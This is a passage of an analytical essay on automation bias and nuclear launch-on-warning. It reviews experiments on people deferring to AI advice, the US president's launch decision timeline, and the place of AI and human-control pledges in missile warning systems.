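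Participants gave some weight to their own memory. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had been 66% confident in it on average, and those who reversed had been 49% confident. They were also less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". Most overestimated the robot, but they did not follow it blindly, so this was not deference in the strict sense.

### Does time pressure raise reliance?

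Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. With other factors held constant, the increase was about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI and 4.1 points when it came from a human. Difficulty increased reliance on both kinds of adviser, with no sign of a larger effect for AI. The harder rounds also had less time and more obscured pictures, and always came last, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of the pictures and the order.

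Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, isolated the effect of time better. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and could change their answers. The experimenters told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

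Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials. Hua and colleagues' explanation is that people who had seen the faces only briefly made more mistakes, so they disagreed more often with an accurate system and had more reason to change.

Hurried people were not clearly more likely to accept the system's mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice cut participants' accuracy by 44% in two-second trials, 45% in five-second trials and 31% in ten-second trials. The pattern suggests that time pressure does harm, but it was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces had found the same pattern, again without statistical significance.

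Time pressure raises reliance on automated advice, but the measured increase is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the shootdowns by itself. Time may matter more because people can use it to gather evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure searched medical X-rays less thoroughly when they had an automated aid. In their own experiment, the faces disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not look again however long they took to answer. Alpha Battery's officers in 2003 and the Russian radar officers in 1995 used their extra time to gather evidence. An experiment in which extra time brought no new evidence would miss most of that benefit.

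### Do experts defer less?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
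|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as the beginners, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The gap between the columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones, so it overstates how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy.

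Horowitz and Kahn measured what people knew about AI and how much they had used it. After AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people with the most background 16%. The researchers compare this pattern to the way beginners in any field tend to become overconfident after learning a little. Participants who were better at the task itself also changed their answers less often. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly did so after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none correctly.

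In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets would follow a wrong AI recommendation about 8% of the time, and the comparison group about 18%.

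The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain this, but they acknowledge that the experiment cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in between, the release of ChatGPT gave many people their first experience of an AI that makes confident mistakes. The comparison group also came from nine countries. Cadets are students, and most have never sat at a warning console, whereas the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message were far more experienced.

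These experiments suggest that Petrov's background made him more likely to doubt the warning, but none of them tested people who knew both the task and the machine as well as he did.

### Good advice that people ignore

People can also trust a machine too little. Hua's participants were right 65% of the time on their own and 79% after seeing the system's verdict. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have scored 92%. They knew the system's accuracy from the start but still overruled many of its correct answers. Hua and colleagues note that this has happened in several other experiments on face matching, luggage screening and medical images.

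The West Point experiment appears to find something similar. Both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials and followed wrong advice in under 10%. The number of trials casts doubt on the 45% figure, however. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI's advice contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so there would have been about 520 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

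The same paper cites the Vincennes as a case of too little trust, on the mistaken grounds that Aegis had identified flight 655 as an airliner. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, but the crew did ignore its altitude data.

People may resist machines more when the question is a moral one. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared robot and human advisers on ethical decisions in military scenarios. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant who had the robot adviser reported following it blindly. But these are self-reports, whereas Holbrook and colleagues recorded what people did. People may also find it easier to reject a computer's moral advice than its identification of what is in a picture. In Holbrook's experiments, changing an identification usually led participants to change their decision about whether to fire.

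Showing a machine's advice only when it differs from the person's own answer may encourage better-judged trust. In an experiment of this kind in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people kept their answer in 84% of cases when they had been right and the AI wrongly contradicted them, but in 41% when they had been wrong and the AI rightly contradicted them. They were therefore not just being stubborn, but their overall performance was not significantly better than when the AI gave its advice every time.

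### Accountability, training and the error record

Holding people accountable for their performance does not seem to help much. Mosier and colleagues did this with some of their pilots, and it made no significant difference. The pilots who *felt* accountable, whatever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people more careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel responsible. The captain of a warship is already accountable for every missile he fires, but that did not prevent the mistakes on Vincennes and Gettysburg.

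Adding a second person did not help either. In another flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong directive or miss a problem that the computer had not flagged. Agreement between two people who rely on the same display is not independent confirmation, and neither was the agreement between Patriot posts on 2 April 2003 that they were seeing a missile.

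Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives that people followed, but not the number of problems they missed. For a warning crew, that would mean fewer launches on false alarms but no better chance of noticing a real attack that the system failed to report. Most of the recent experiments cannot measure missed problems, because the machine always gives an answer.

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes has helped in some experiments and not in others. Holbrook's robot said it was fallible, and most people followed it anyway. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a 2026 experiment on classifying tissue samples, reports that a warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's errors.

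Information about testing can also change how much people rely on a system. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested. The matched public group barely distinguished between the two. The cadets' response was sensible, but it did not protect them from bad advice, because the experimenters made both advisers equally unreliable.

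An operator cannot judge from a system's general reputation or overall accuracy whether a particular verdict is likely to be wrong. Hua's participants had an exact accuracy figure, and it did not help them pick out the system's errors. The Gettysburg's watch would have needed to know that friendly aircraft were appearing without their IFF marks that night. A list of the circumstances in which a system fails might be more useful than its average accuracy, but these experiments did not test one.

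Another approach is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports that this worked for trainee teachers. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most of them still deferred to the machine, so this is not a complete solution.

### How far the laboratory is from a warning centre

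The volunteers in these experiments were mostly students, online participants and members of the public, with a few groups of professionals. They risked little beyond a wrong answer. Participants in Holbrook's simulation said they took the task seriously, but the researchers did not consider it particularly stressful. A Patriot crew that fears a missile is about to hit them may think less clearly than a volunteer, or may pay much closer attention. We cannot learn which effect is larger from experiments that involve no danger.

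Warning crews also see the machine's answer first. Participants in the aircraft, drone and face experiments formed an opinion before they saw any advice, but an officer whose screen suddenly reports a missile launch usually has no opinion yet. If judging first makes people more resistant to wrong advice, as the experiment with trainee teachers suggests, these experiments may underestimate how often a warning crew would accept a false alarm.

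The machines in these experiments also make far more mistakes than a warning system could. Their advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone experiments, in 12 of the 40 cases after the radiologists' opening run, and in 6 of the 78 face-matching cases. A nuclear warning officer might serve for years without seeing a false report of a major attack. In a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Years without a false alarm could therefore build more trust than a half-hour experiment would.

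How far people should trust a warning also depends on how rare attacks are. Because half the face pairs in Hua's experiment matched, the system's "same" answers were right 92.3% of the time, and participants would have done best to accept them. In peacetime, missile attacks are so rare that even a very accurate sensor's alarms are nearly all false, so routinely accepting them in a warning centre would be disastrous.

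## What a US president would be told, and how long he would have

No US president has had to decide whether to answer a reported missile attack. Inquiries into the ships and batteries asked what evidence reached the person who decided, whether he could refuse, and how long he had. We can ask the same questions about the president's launch procedure. The government document *Controlling the Use of Nuclear Weapons* is not public, but the Pentagon's Nuclear Matters Handbook and other open papers outline the system, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), a website that republishes policy analyses.

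In 1973 Bruce Blair spent a night in a Montana launch centre with his keys out, waiting for an order to fire that never came. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, gives his own minute-by-minute reconstruction of a launch on warning, which assumes that Russia fires only land-based missiles.

### From detection to order

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles | 1 |
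| 1 to 4 | Warning teams assess the detection and report no, medium or high confidence | 3 |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in his advisers | 5 |
| 9 to 10 | An officer briefs him on the threat and the options | 1 |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides, while ground radars pick up the missiles | 7 |
| 17 to 18 | He states his choice and proves his identity | 1 |
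| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon's command centre writes and sends the order | 2 |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the codes and unlock their missiles | 2 |
| 22 to 27 | The silo missiles leave | 5 |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads land | |

A one-star general or a colonel on duty at the Pentagon briefs the president. In about one minute he covers the threat, the possible responses, their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and his own recommendation. Meanwhile, a military aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. The head of Strategic Command, or a deputy, also explains which forces each option would use and which it would hold back.

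The official outline describes a fuller briefing. The president would hear how likely a strike is to achieve its aims and what its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications would be, then probably weigh the advice of the defense secretary and other senior advisers. Nobody could cover that in a minute. Both descriptions can be true, because the official outline fits decisions made with more time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, writes that a launch on warning may leave minutes, while in other scenarios leaders may have days or weeks.

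The president alone has the legal authority to order a launch. Once he has chosen, the Pentagon challenges him to identify himself with the "Gold Codes", which confirm only his identity. The defense secretary has no formal part in confirming the order. The military, not the president, holds the codes that authorise a launch. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet. Blair says he knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one, though he does not say how anyone caught the mistake.

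### How seven minutes becomes eleven, two or none

Of the 27 minutes before the first warhead lands, the steps before the president's decision take ten and the steps after it take ten, which leaves him seven. Small changes in how long those steps take therefore have a large effect on his time to decide.

| Change to the timeline | Minutes left to decide |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Staff reach the president in one minute, not five | 11 |
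| The first warheads land after 30 minutes, not 27 | 10 |
| The warning teams need eight minutes, not three | 2 |
| The president waits for radars that report at minute 15 | 2 |
| Submarines fire the missiles, which land after 15 minutes | None, because the other steps take 20 |

The last row is consistent with Blair's conclusion that missiles from submarines near the coast could rule out a launch on warning. Russia could also combine the two kinds of attack. If a submarine's missile would hit Washington at minute 15, and the Pentagon needs about three minutes to record the president's choice and send the order, he would have to choose by minute 12, whatever was happening to the silos. Cruise missiles fired from coastal waters might arrive without warning.

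The deadline at minute 17 also depends on the goal of launching every silo missile before the first warhead lands. A president who accepts losing some or all of them can take longer.

The timing of the radars matters more than any of these changes. The radars would supply the evidence most likely to settle the matter, but in Blair's timeline they detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, after the briefing on how to retaliate. In the earlier crisis example, which used invented figures, one sensor's alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, and a leader needed 99% certainty to launch. If the radars then report missiles too, and their errors are independent of the satellites' errors, the chance rises to about 99.9%. If they detect nothing, it falls to about 1%. If instead one satellite false alarm in ten had a cause that also produced a false alarm on the radars, their agreement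 would raise the chance to only about 91%.

Past false alarms give some idea of how long it takes to expose a mistake. In June 1980 NORAD told SAC within about three minutes that there was no attack. The November 1979 conference took less than six minutes, and Russian officers in 1995 needed about ten. All of these fit within the 16 minutes between detection and decision in Blair's timeline. But the November 1979 display showed submarine-launched missiles. If those would have taken 15 minutes to arrive, a president who wanted to fire the silo missiles before they landed would have had to choose by minute 5, probably before the conference had rejected the alarm.

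Blair writes that in the two most frightening American alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert when the protocol allowed three, and their superiors fired them on the spot. If he is right, the crews lost their jobs for taking the time they needed to find the mistake. But he does not name the alarms or give a source, and eight minutes is longer than the time in Harold Brown's memorandum on the 1979 alarm.

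### Why the published figures differ

Writers give different figures mostly because they are timing different things. QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI*, a partial copy of a Vox article, gives the president "two or three minutes at most", counted after the military has confirmed the attack and briefed him. That is close to the two minutes left in Blair's timeline if the radars report late. Ronald Reagan said he would have six minutes. Blair also writes "roughly six" in his text, though his timeline gives seven.

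General George Lee Butler, who commanded US nuclear forces from 1991 to 1994, said a president would have ten minutes to grasp the situation, hear the options and choose. A *New York Times* report on a simulation, quoted by Princeton SGS, describes a 15-minute window, about as long as the whole process from detection to decision.

None of these figures is official. The seven-minute figure also depends on the staff finding the president quickly, the call connecting and the president understanding the cards at first sight.

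### What Butler and Blair claim

Butler's best-known statement is that the military built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Blair quotes it from a 1998 book by the journalist Jonathan Schell, in a passage that draws on four pages of the book and has three cuts. In that passage, Butler says that policy assumed the United States could absorb a first wave of attacks, but the planners never accepted this. He was therefore describing the design of the Cold War plan, and "invariably" is an untested prediction about how presidents would act.

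Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon and White House official under five presidents, agrees with Butler about the plan. In a chapter of Butler's memoir, quoted in 2016 by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation, he wrote that the plan left no room to wait until enemy warheads exploded, and that the senior targeting officers could not believe a president would decline to launch on warning. Miller had fought those officers for access to the target list, so he was not a neutral witness. But his agreement with Butler is more persuasive because he still favours a large nuclear arsenal, while Butler came to favour abolishing nuclear weapons. Miller also says that officials fixed many of the problems he found.

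Butler himself took part each month in a drill in which somebody played the president over the telephone. He says the stand-in always asked what he recommended, which put the weight of the decision on him. The article does not report what he recommended or whether the stand-ins followed his advice. If they always did, they were approving a general's choice. A real president might do the same, since he would know much less than the head of his nuclear forces. But asking an expert can also be a way to look for contrary evidence, if the expert is free to say that the warning looks wrong.

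Blair goes further than Butler, calling launch on warning the opposite of a deliberative process and writing that it "turns humans into virtual automatons". His evidence is strongest for the launch crews, because he served in one. A missile officer typically carries out hundreds of mock launches in a few years, and Blair and his crewmate could fire their missiles within one or two minutes of receiving an order. On the presidency he relies on other people's accounts. He reports that people who stand in for the president in exercises complain of being "jammed" into deciding too early on too little information, but he names none of them. He also attributes blunt remarks about the lack of time to George W. Bush and Barack Obama without giving a source for either.

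SAC's engine starts in June 1980 partly support the claim, because written instructions did produce deference lower in the chain of command. But the president's checklist includes a question, and he can answer no. Butler and Blair establish that the procedure gives him much more help in saying yes than no.

### Presidents rarely practise

Butler received test calls at least once a month, without warning, wherever he was, according to Truthout's *Ex-Chief of Nuclear Forces Still Dismayed by Deterrence Theory*. Presidents have let others play their part in these exercises. Dan Karbler, a retired lieutenant general who advised the makers of the film *A House of Dynamite*, told CBS he believed Reagan was the last president to take part in one, New Politics reports. The exercises are secret, so a later president may have taken part without Karbler knowing.

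Lieutenant General George Miller told Blair that he stood beside Jimmy Carter during an exercise that simulated a limited Soviet strike. Carter reacted angrily and ordered a massive counterattack, which all but guaranteed that the Soviet Union would fire the missiles it had held back. The story is second-hand and concerns a single drill, but it suggests that a hurried president might choose a disastrous response even when the warning is true.

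Presidents have apparently received some live warnings as well. Blair writes that on several occasions Bush and Obama were told in real time of ambiguous threats, because newer missiles can change course and nobody could predict where they would land. He gives no dates and does not suggest that either president came close to deciding to launch. Boris Yeltsin is also said to have received such a warning, in 1995.

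### The Nuclear Biscuit

Presidents rarely practise the launch decision, so researchers have tested other people in the president's role. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the president's codes. In late 2021 they ran it with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

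ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a repost of a *Guardian* reporter's account, describes a simulation of such a warning. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and that there is high confidence they are heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos. The national security adviser is stuck in traffic, and the military aide has been trained to say nothing. The participant has a few minutes to choose a response.

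Riles's podcast page about an interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even after warnings about uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Weiner found that people fell back on phrases they had learned and tried to protect military assets before human lives. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that a president may well not decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes.

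I would treat the two-thirds with caution.

The figure comes from a summary of an interview, which does not give the number of participants or separate the students from the professionals. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of what participants did and said, so other researchers will be able to check the figure. The project's main funder was Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair co-founded. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* gives the aim as making people grapple with the consequences of current strategy, and the group's director called for an end to launch on warning on the same occasion. The designers were building a demonstration as well as an experiment, though that does not make the result wrong.

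The share of participants who launched also does not measure how many deferred to the alarm, because someone who hears "high confidence" and 299 missiles may weigh the evidence and still launch. A useful test would compare people who were told that the alarm might be false with people who were not. If both groups launched equally often, the caution would have made no difference, and participants would seem to be ratifying the alarm. A third of the participants refused to launch, so the setting did not make a launch inevitable.

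Students are poor substitutes for a president in most respects. But a president may also be facing the decision for the first time, so in their inexperience students may resemble a president more than students in a simulated cockpit resemble pilots.

### An option that may be missing from the card

Weiner has also tested whether the list of options affects the decision. The president can always decline to launch, but his advisers may not say so. In a survey experiment reported in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people chose not to launch when the list included that option than when it offered only strikes with different death tolls. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that these people wanted to refuse all along but, under pressure, would not have thought of it without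 the prompt.

A related study by Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, found that adding options can instead make people more willing to use nuclear weapons. They asked people whether they would use one against Iran to save American troops. Some people who had refused a single strike accepted it when it was offered alongside a much deadlier one, which made the first look moderate. The scenario involved starting a nuclear war, with no incoming missiles, so it is weaker evidence than Weiner's experiment about how people respond to a warning.

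Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. The change would cost almost nothing and take no time from the seven minutes. Its effect on a president is unknown, since the volunteers were members of the public answering a survey. The real cards are secret and may already include such a line.

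### Whether a president could wait

The case for waiting starts with the submarines, which would survive a first strike on the silos and would fire after it even in a launch on warning. The bombers would follow eight to twelve hours after the Russian launch. A president who decides to wait at minute 17 loses at most the silo missiles, and learns for certain whether the attack is real. The doctrine's requirement of unambiguous warning is also meant to protect him, and the radars should have checked the satellites' report by minute 15.

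Blair wanted launch on warning abolished, but he thought waiting was dangerous too. Submarines could survive for days, weeks or months, but he expected the network that carries the president's orders to collapse within minutes, or at most hours, after a first strike. He had served as a support officer for Looking Glass, the airborne command post meant to pass on orders if the ground centres were destroyed. Studies at the time predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would make the plane impossible to steer. Engineers have since protected the aircraft against that, but Blair thought other weaknesses had remained or grown worse. He proposed rebuilding the command network so that a president could wait without losing the ability to order a response.

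By Blair's account, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized senior commanders to launch after confirmed nuclear strikes if they lost contact with the leadership. This eased the pressure to launch on warning, but it also gave more people the power to launch. Bill Clinton withdrew the authority in about 1993, and Blair says William Perry, Clinton's defense secretary, confirmed this to him. A president who chose to wait would now probably have to decide in the same few minutes who may order a launch if he dies.

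The disagreement affects the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the 99-to-1 ratio of harms, and so the 99% threshold, assumed that waiting would lose the ability to retaliate. If waiting carries only a one in ten chance of that loss, a false launch becomes 990 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, and the threshold rises to about 99.9%. Even in a crisis, satellites and radars that agree, with independent errors, would only just reach it. The case for waiting depends largely on whether the order could still get through.

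### Launch on warning in US policy

Military planners wanted the option of launching on warning before the technology allowed it. According to the National Security Archive, they found it "wholly unacceptable" to base American strategy on retaliating after a Soviet strike. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised the White House, noted that sensors able to detect a launch would give enough time to fire American missiles before Soviet ones destroyed them. According to Blair, the satellites of the early 1970s made this feasible.

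Insiders objected to launch on warning from the start, but successive administrations kept the option. The National Security Archive (2019) published a critique by William Odom, the White House aide who took the night calls of 1979 and 1980, together with Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning, which covered launch on warning.

In 2013 Obama's guidance told the Pentagon to rely less on launch under attack but to keep it available to the president. Blair wrote that the guidance was still in force in January 2020. Officials told the Center for Public Integrity in 2016 that launch under attack remained an option in the war plan but was no longer the required response. This contradicts the common popular account, in which US policy is to retaliate as soon as electronic warnings are confirmed, as the writer Annie Jacobsen puts it in a passage quoted by New Politics. The officials' version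 is better supported, though even when the plan leaves a president free to wait, the drills, the cards and the short time available can still favour a launch.

According to Blair, a 2019 report from the Pentagon's in-house research centre argued that it helps the US if Russia fears a rushed president might overreact, because Russia would then be less confident of managing an escalation. Blair thought the argument treated the chance of a catastrophic mistake as an asset.

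The position in 2026 is less certain. In September 2025 Shanahan still listed launch on warning among the scenarios a president could face. The guidance is secret, and a president can replace it without publishing the new text.

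## AI in warning systems and the rule that a human decides

In Blair's timeline, the president's few minutes start only after other people, working from computer screens, have decided what to tell him. Since 2022 several governments have promised that a human will control any use of nuclear weapons, but those promises mainly concern the president's decision. American officials want the warning stage before it to use more machine learning, meaning software that learns its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

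### What officials say and what outsiders infer

Whether AI already helps to detect nuclear attacks depends partly on what counts as AI. In January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on AI in nuclear command. Sarah Mineiro, a space consultant who used to work at the Pentagon, said there that AI tools are already used throughout the analysis of missile-warning data and the systems that turn it into an attack assessment (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). But she was using a definition from US law broad enough to include most software that makes predictions or recommendations.

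A month later, a workshop of 30 officials and specialists distinguished more finely between kinds of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The participants thought the United States used "classic AI", which follows programmed rules, to combine early-warning data from several command centres, and was "likely exploring" machine learning. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that writes text. That September, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. His statement is consistent with the others only if he meant machine learning and not rule-based AI.

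American officials have said less, but their statements point towards more AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep it subordinate to human authority. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of missile threats. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), requires the software to display data within five seconds of receiving them. The software's alerts should support workflows in which an analyst approves each step, a human supervises, or nobody intervenes.

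The request does not mention nuclear warning, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treats it as a missile defence project. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an essay for an American arms control group, presents it as a sign of what could come to nuclear warning. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that, at the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" to AI for intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

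The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws a more alarming conclusion from contracts and commanders' remarks, that the military will probably use AI to predict launches before they happen. Such a warning would be harder to check than any in the earlier sections, because no missile would yet be in flight for a radar to find.

Evidence about China is mostly conjecture. Participants at the workshop thought that China's armed forces might want AI to help their nuclear forces survive an attack, and that the United States and China each assumed the other was pursuing it. Mineiro said only that Russia had invested heavily in AI, which does not show that its warning system uses machine learning. Russia's satellites and radars had automatic classification decades ago, so even without new technology, a Russian officer could receive a classification without being able to see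 how the system reached it.

### What the promises cover

| Text | Operative words | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, through "informing" |
| Working paper by France, Britain and the United States for the UN, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, though it does not mention AI |
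| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |

The two 2022 texts are the broadest because they cover what informs a president, which plainly includes a missile warning. The American government later proposed the same wording to other countries in the first draft of a declaration on military AI. According to Shanahan, the final version dropped that wording and does not mention nuclear weapons.

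Even the broad wording demands little of a warning centre, since an operator who releases every alert the software produces would satisfy it.

Congress chose narrower wording, asking for human action "in execution of" the president's decisions, as shown in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a copy of the provision in a database of AI laws. Read literally, this keeps humans in the steps after he has decided, such as crews turning keys. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a chance to strengthen "early warning networks". Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes the same bargain, in which AI may enter early warning and humans keep the final authorisation. The provision says that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards, but it attaches no test, report or penalty.

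The Biden-Xi understanding is even narrower and is not binding, but it matters because China joined. By the workshop's count, four of the five major nuclear powers, all but Russia, had now made some such pledge. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials call the understanding only a starting point.

Congress has since added general rules on AI, but apparently none on its use in nuclear warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a new Pentagon team to set standards for testing AI models and a security policy against tampering with training data. Both could apply to warning systems, but neither is specific to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* (2025), an overview of the act's nuclear provisions, mentions none on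 AI.

The House passed its version of the next year's bill in July 2026 with a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* (2026), but Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version. In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) was still calling for governments to turn the "broad political principle" of human launch authority into working safeguards.

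### Why a learned system may be harder to doubt

The false attack warnings of June 1980 looked wrong because a faulty chip was inserting digits at random, and random digits don't tend to resemble an attack. Software trained to recognise attacks raises the alarm when the data resemble an attack, so its false alarms would tend to look convincing.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig asks the reader to replace the 1980 numbers with a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI. An officer who doubts the assessment calls the higher centre, as SAC reportedly called NORAD. If nobody there knows how the software reached its assessment, the call may not resolve the doubt, because the centre can only repeat what the software produced.

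The argument also requires that the higher centre be unable to read the satellite and radar data without the AI. Otherwise, a call would still help. NORAD's staff did not know in 1980 why SAC was seeing missiles, either, but they could use their own sensors to contradict the display. Podvig himself suspects that AI differs from older technology only in degree, and he puts more weight on how planners design the network and what they assume about the enemy.

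Software that blends everything into one alert makes that condition harder to meet. It also makes people more likely to count the same evidence twice. If the software has already raised its estimate of an attack because of intelligence reports of a crisis, an officer who sees the alert, remembers the crisis and becomes more certain is counting the crisis twice. The Patriot crew made a similar mistake with the Tornado's silent transponder, which the software had already taken into account. Shanahan worries about a less visible version, in which analysts outside the nuclear system use AI to write assessments and leaders never learn that AI shaped them.

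Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argued against Mineiro at CSIS, also objected that AI systems cope badly with situations unlike those in their training, and that nobody has records of a nuclear war to train them on. He feared that a system would work well in peacetime, earn people's trust and then fail in a crisis. A nuclear warning system cannot be allowed to improve through real use and real accidents, as self-driving cars did.

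His objection is weaker for detection than for attack assessment. Engineers have many recorded launches from tests, space flights and conventional wars, so software can learn what a rocket looks like to a satellite. A president most needs to know whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack, and engineers have no examples of that. They can simulate attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours companies that can generate synthetic data. But software trained on simulations learns the planners' idea of an attack and may miss a real one that differs from it.

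AI has improved since the debate, which weakens Scharre's description of it as "completely unreliable". But improvement does not supply the missing records or solve the problem of testing. To be 95% sure that a system raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days, testers need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. The Defense Innovation Unit lists support for continuous retraining as an advantage, but strictly speaking the count starts again each time engineers retrain the software.

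Scharre also compared failures in ordinary software with failures in neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. When ordinary software goes wrong, engineers can usually read the code and inputs and find out why. A neural network spreads its reasoning over an enormous number of connections that nobody can read like code. Even if an AI can describe its reasons, the description may not match what produced the answer. NORAD could at least redesign the filler message after 1980, but after a learned system's false alarm, crews might hear that engineers had retrained it without learning which alarms to distrust.

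### The case for AI assistance

Mineiro wanted AI to process sensor data, classify objects and calculate flight paths, so that the human would have more of a missile's 25 to 30 minute flight to think. She did not want it to release weapons or draft the response to an attack.

By a rough estimate from Blair's timeline, if AI cut the warning teams' three minutes to one, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. That would be a real improvement, but the faster analysis would not help staff reach him sooner or make the radars report earlier. The extra minutes would be most useful if he spent them waiting for the radars' report. The workshop's participants warned that faster analysis might instead encourage faster decisions, and noted that changes in doctrine could also give the president more time.

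Agahi argues that AI could make warnings more accurate. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also compare a heat signature with those of known missiles. It could detect odd sensor behaviour too, which might have helped in 1983, when sunlight probably caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm, if the software had been trained on data from similar lighting.

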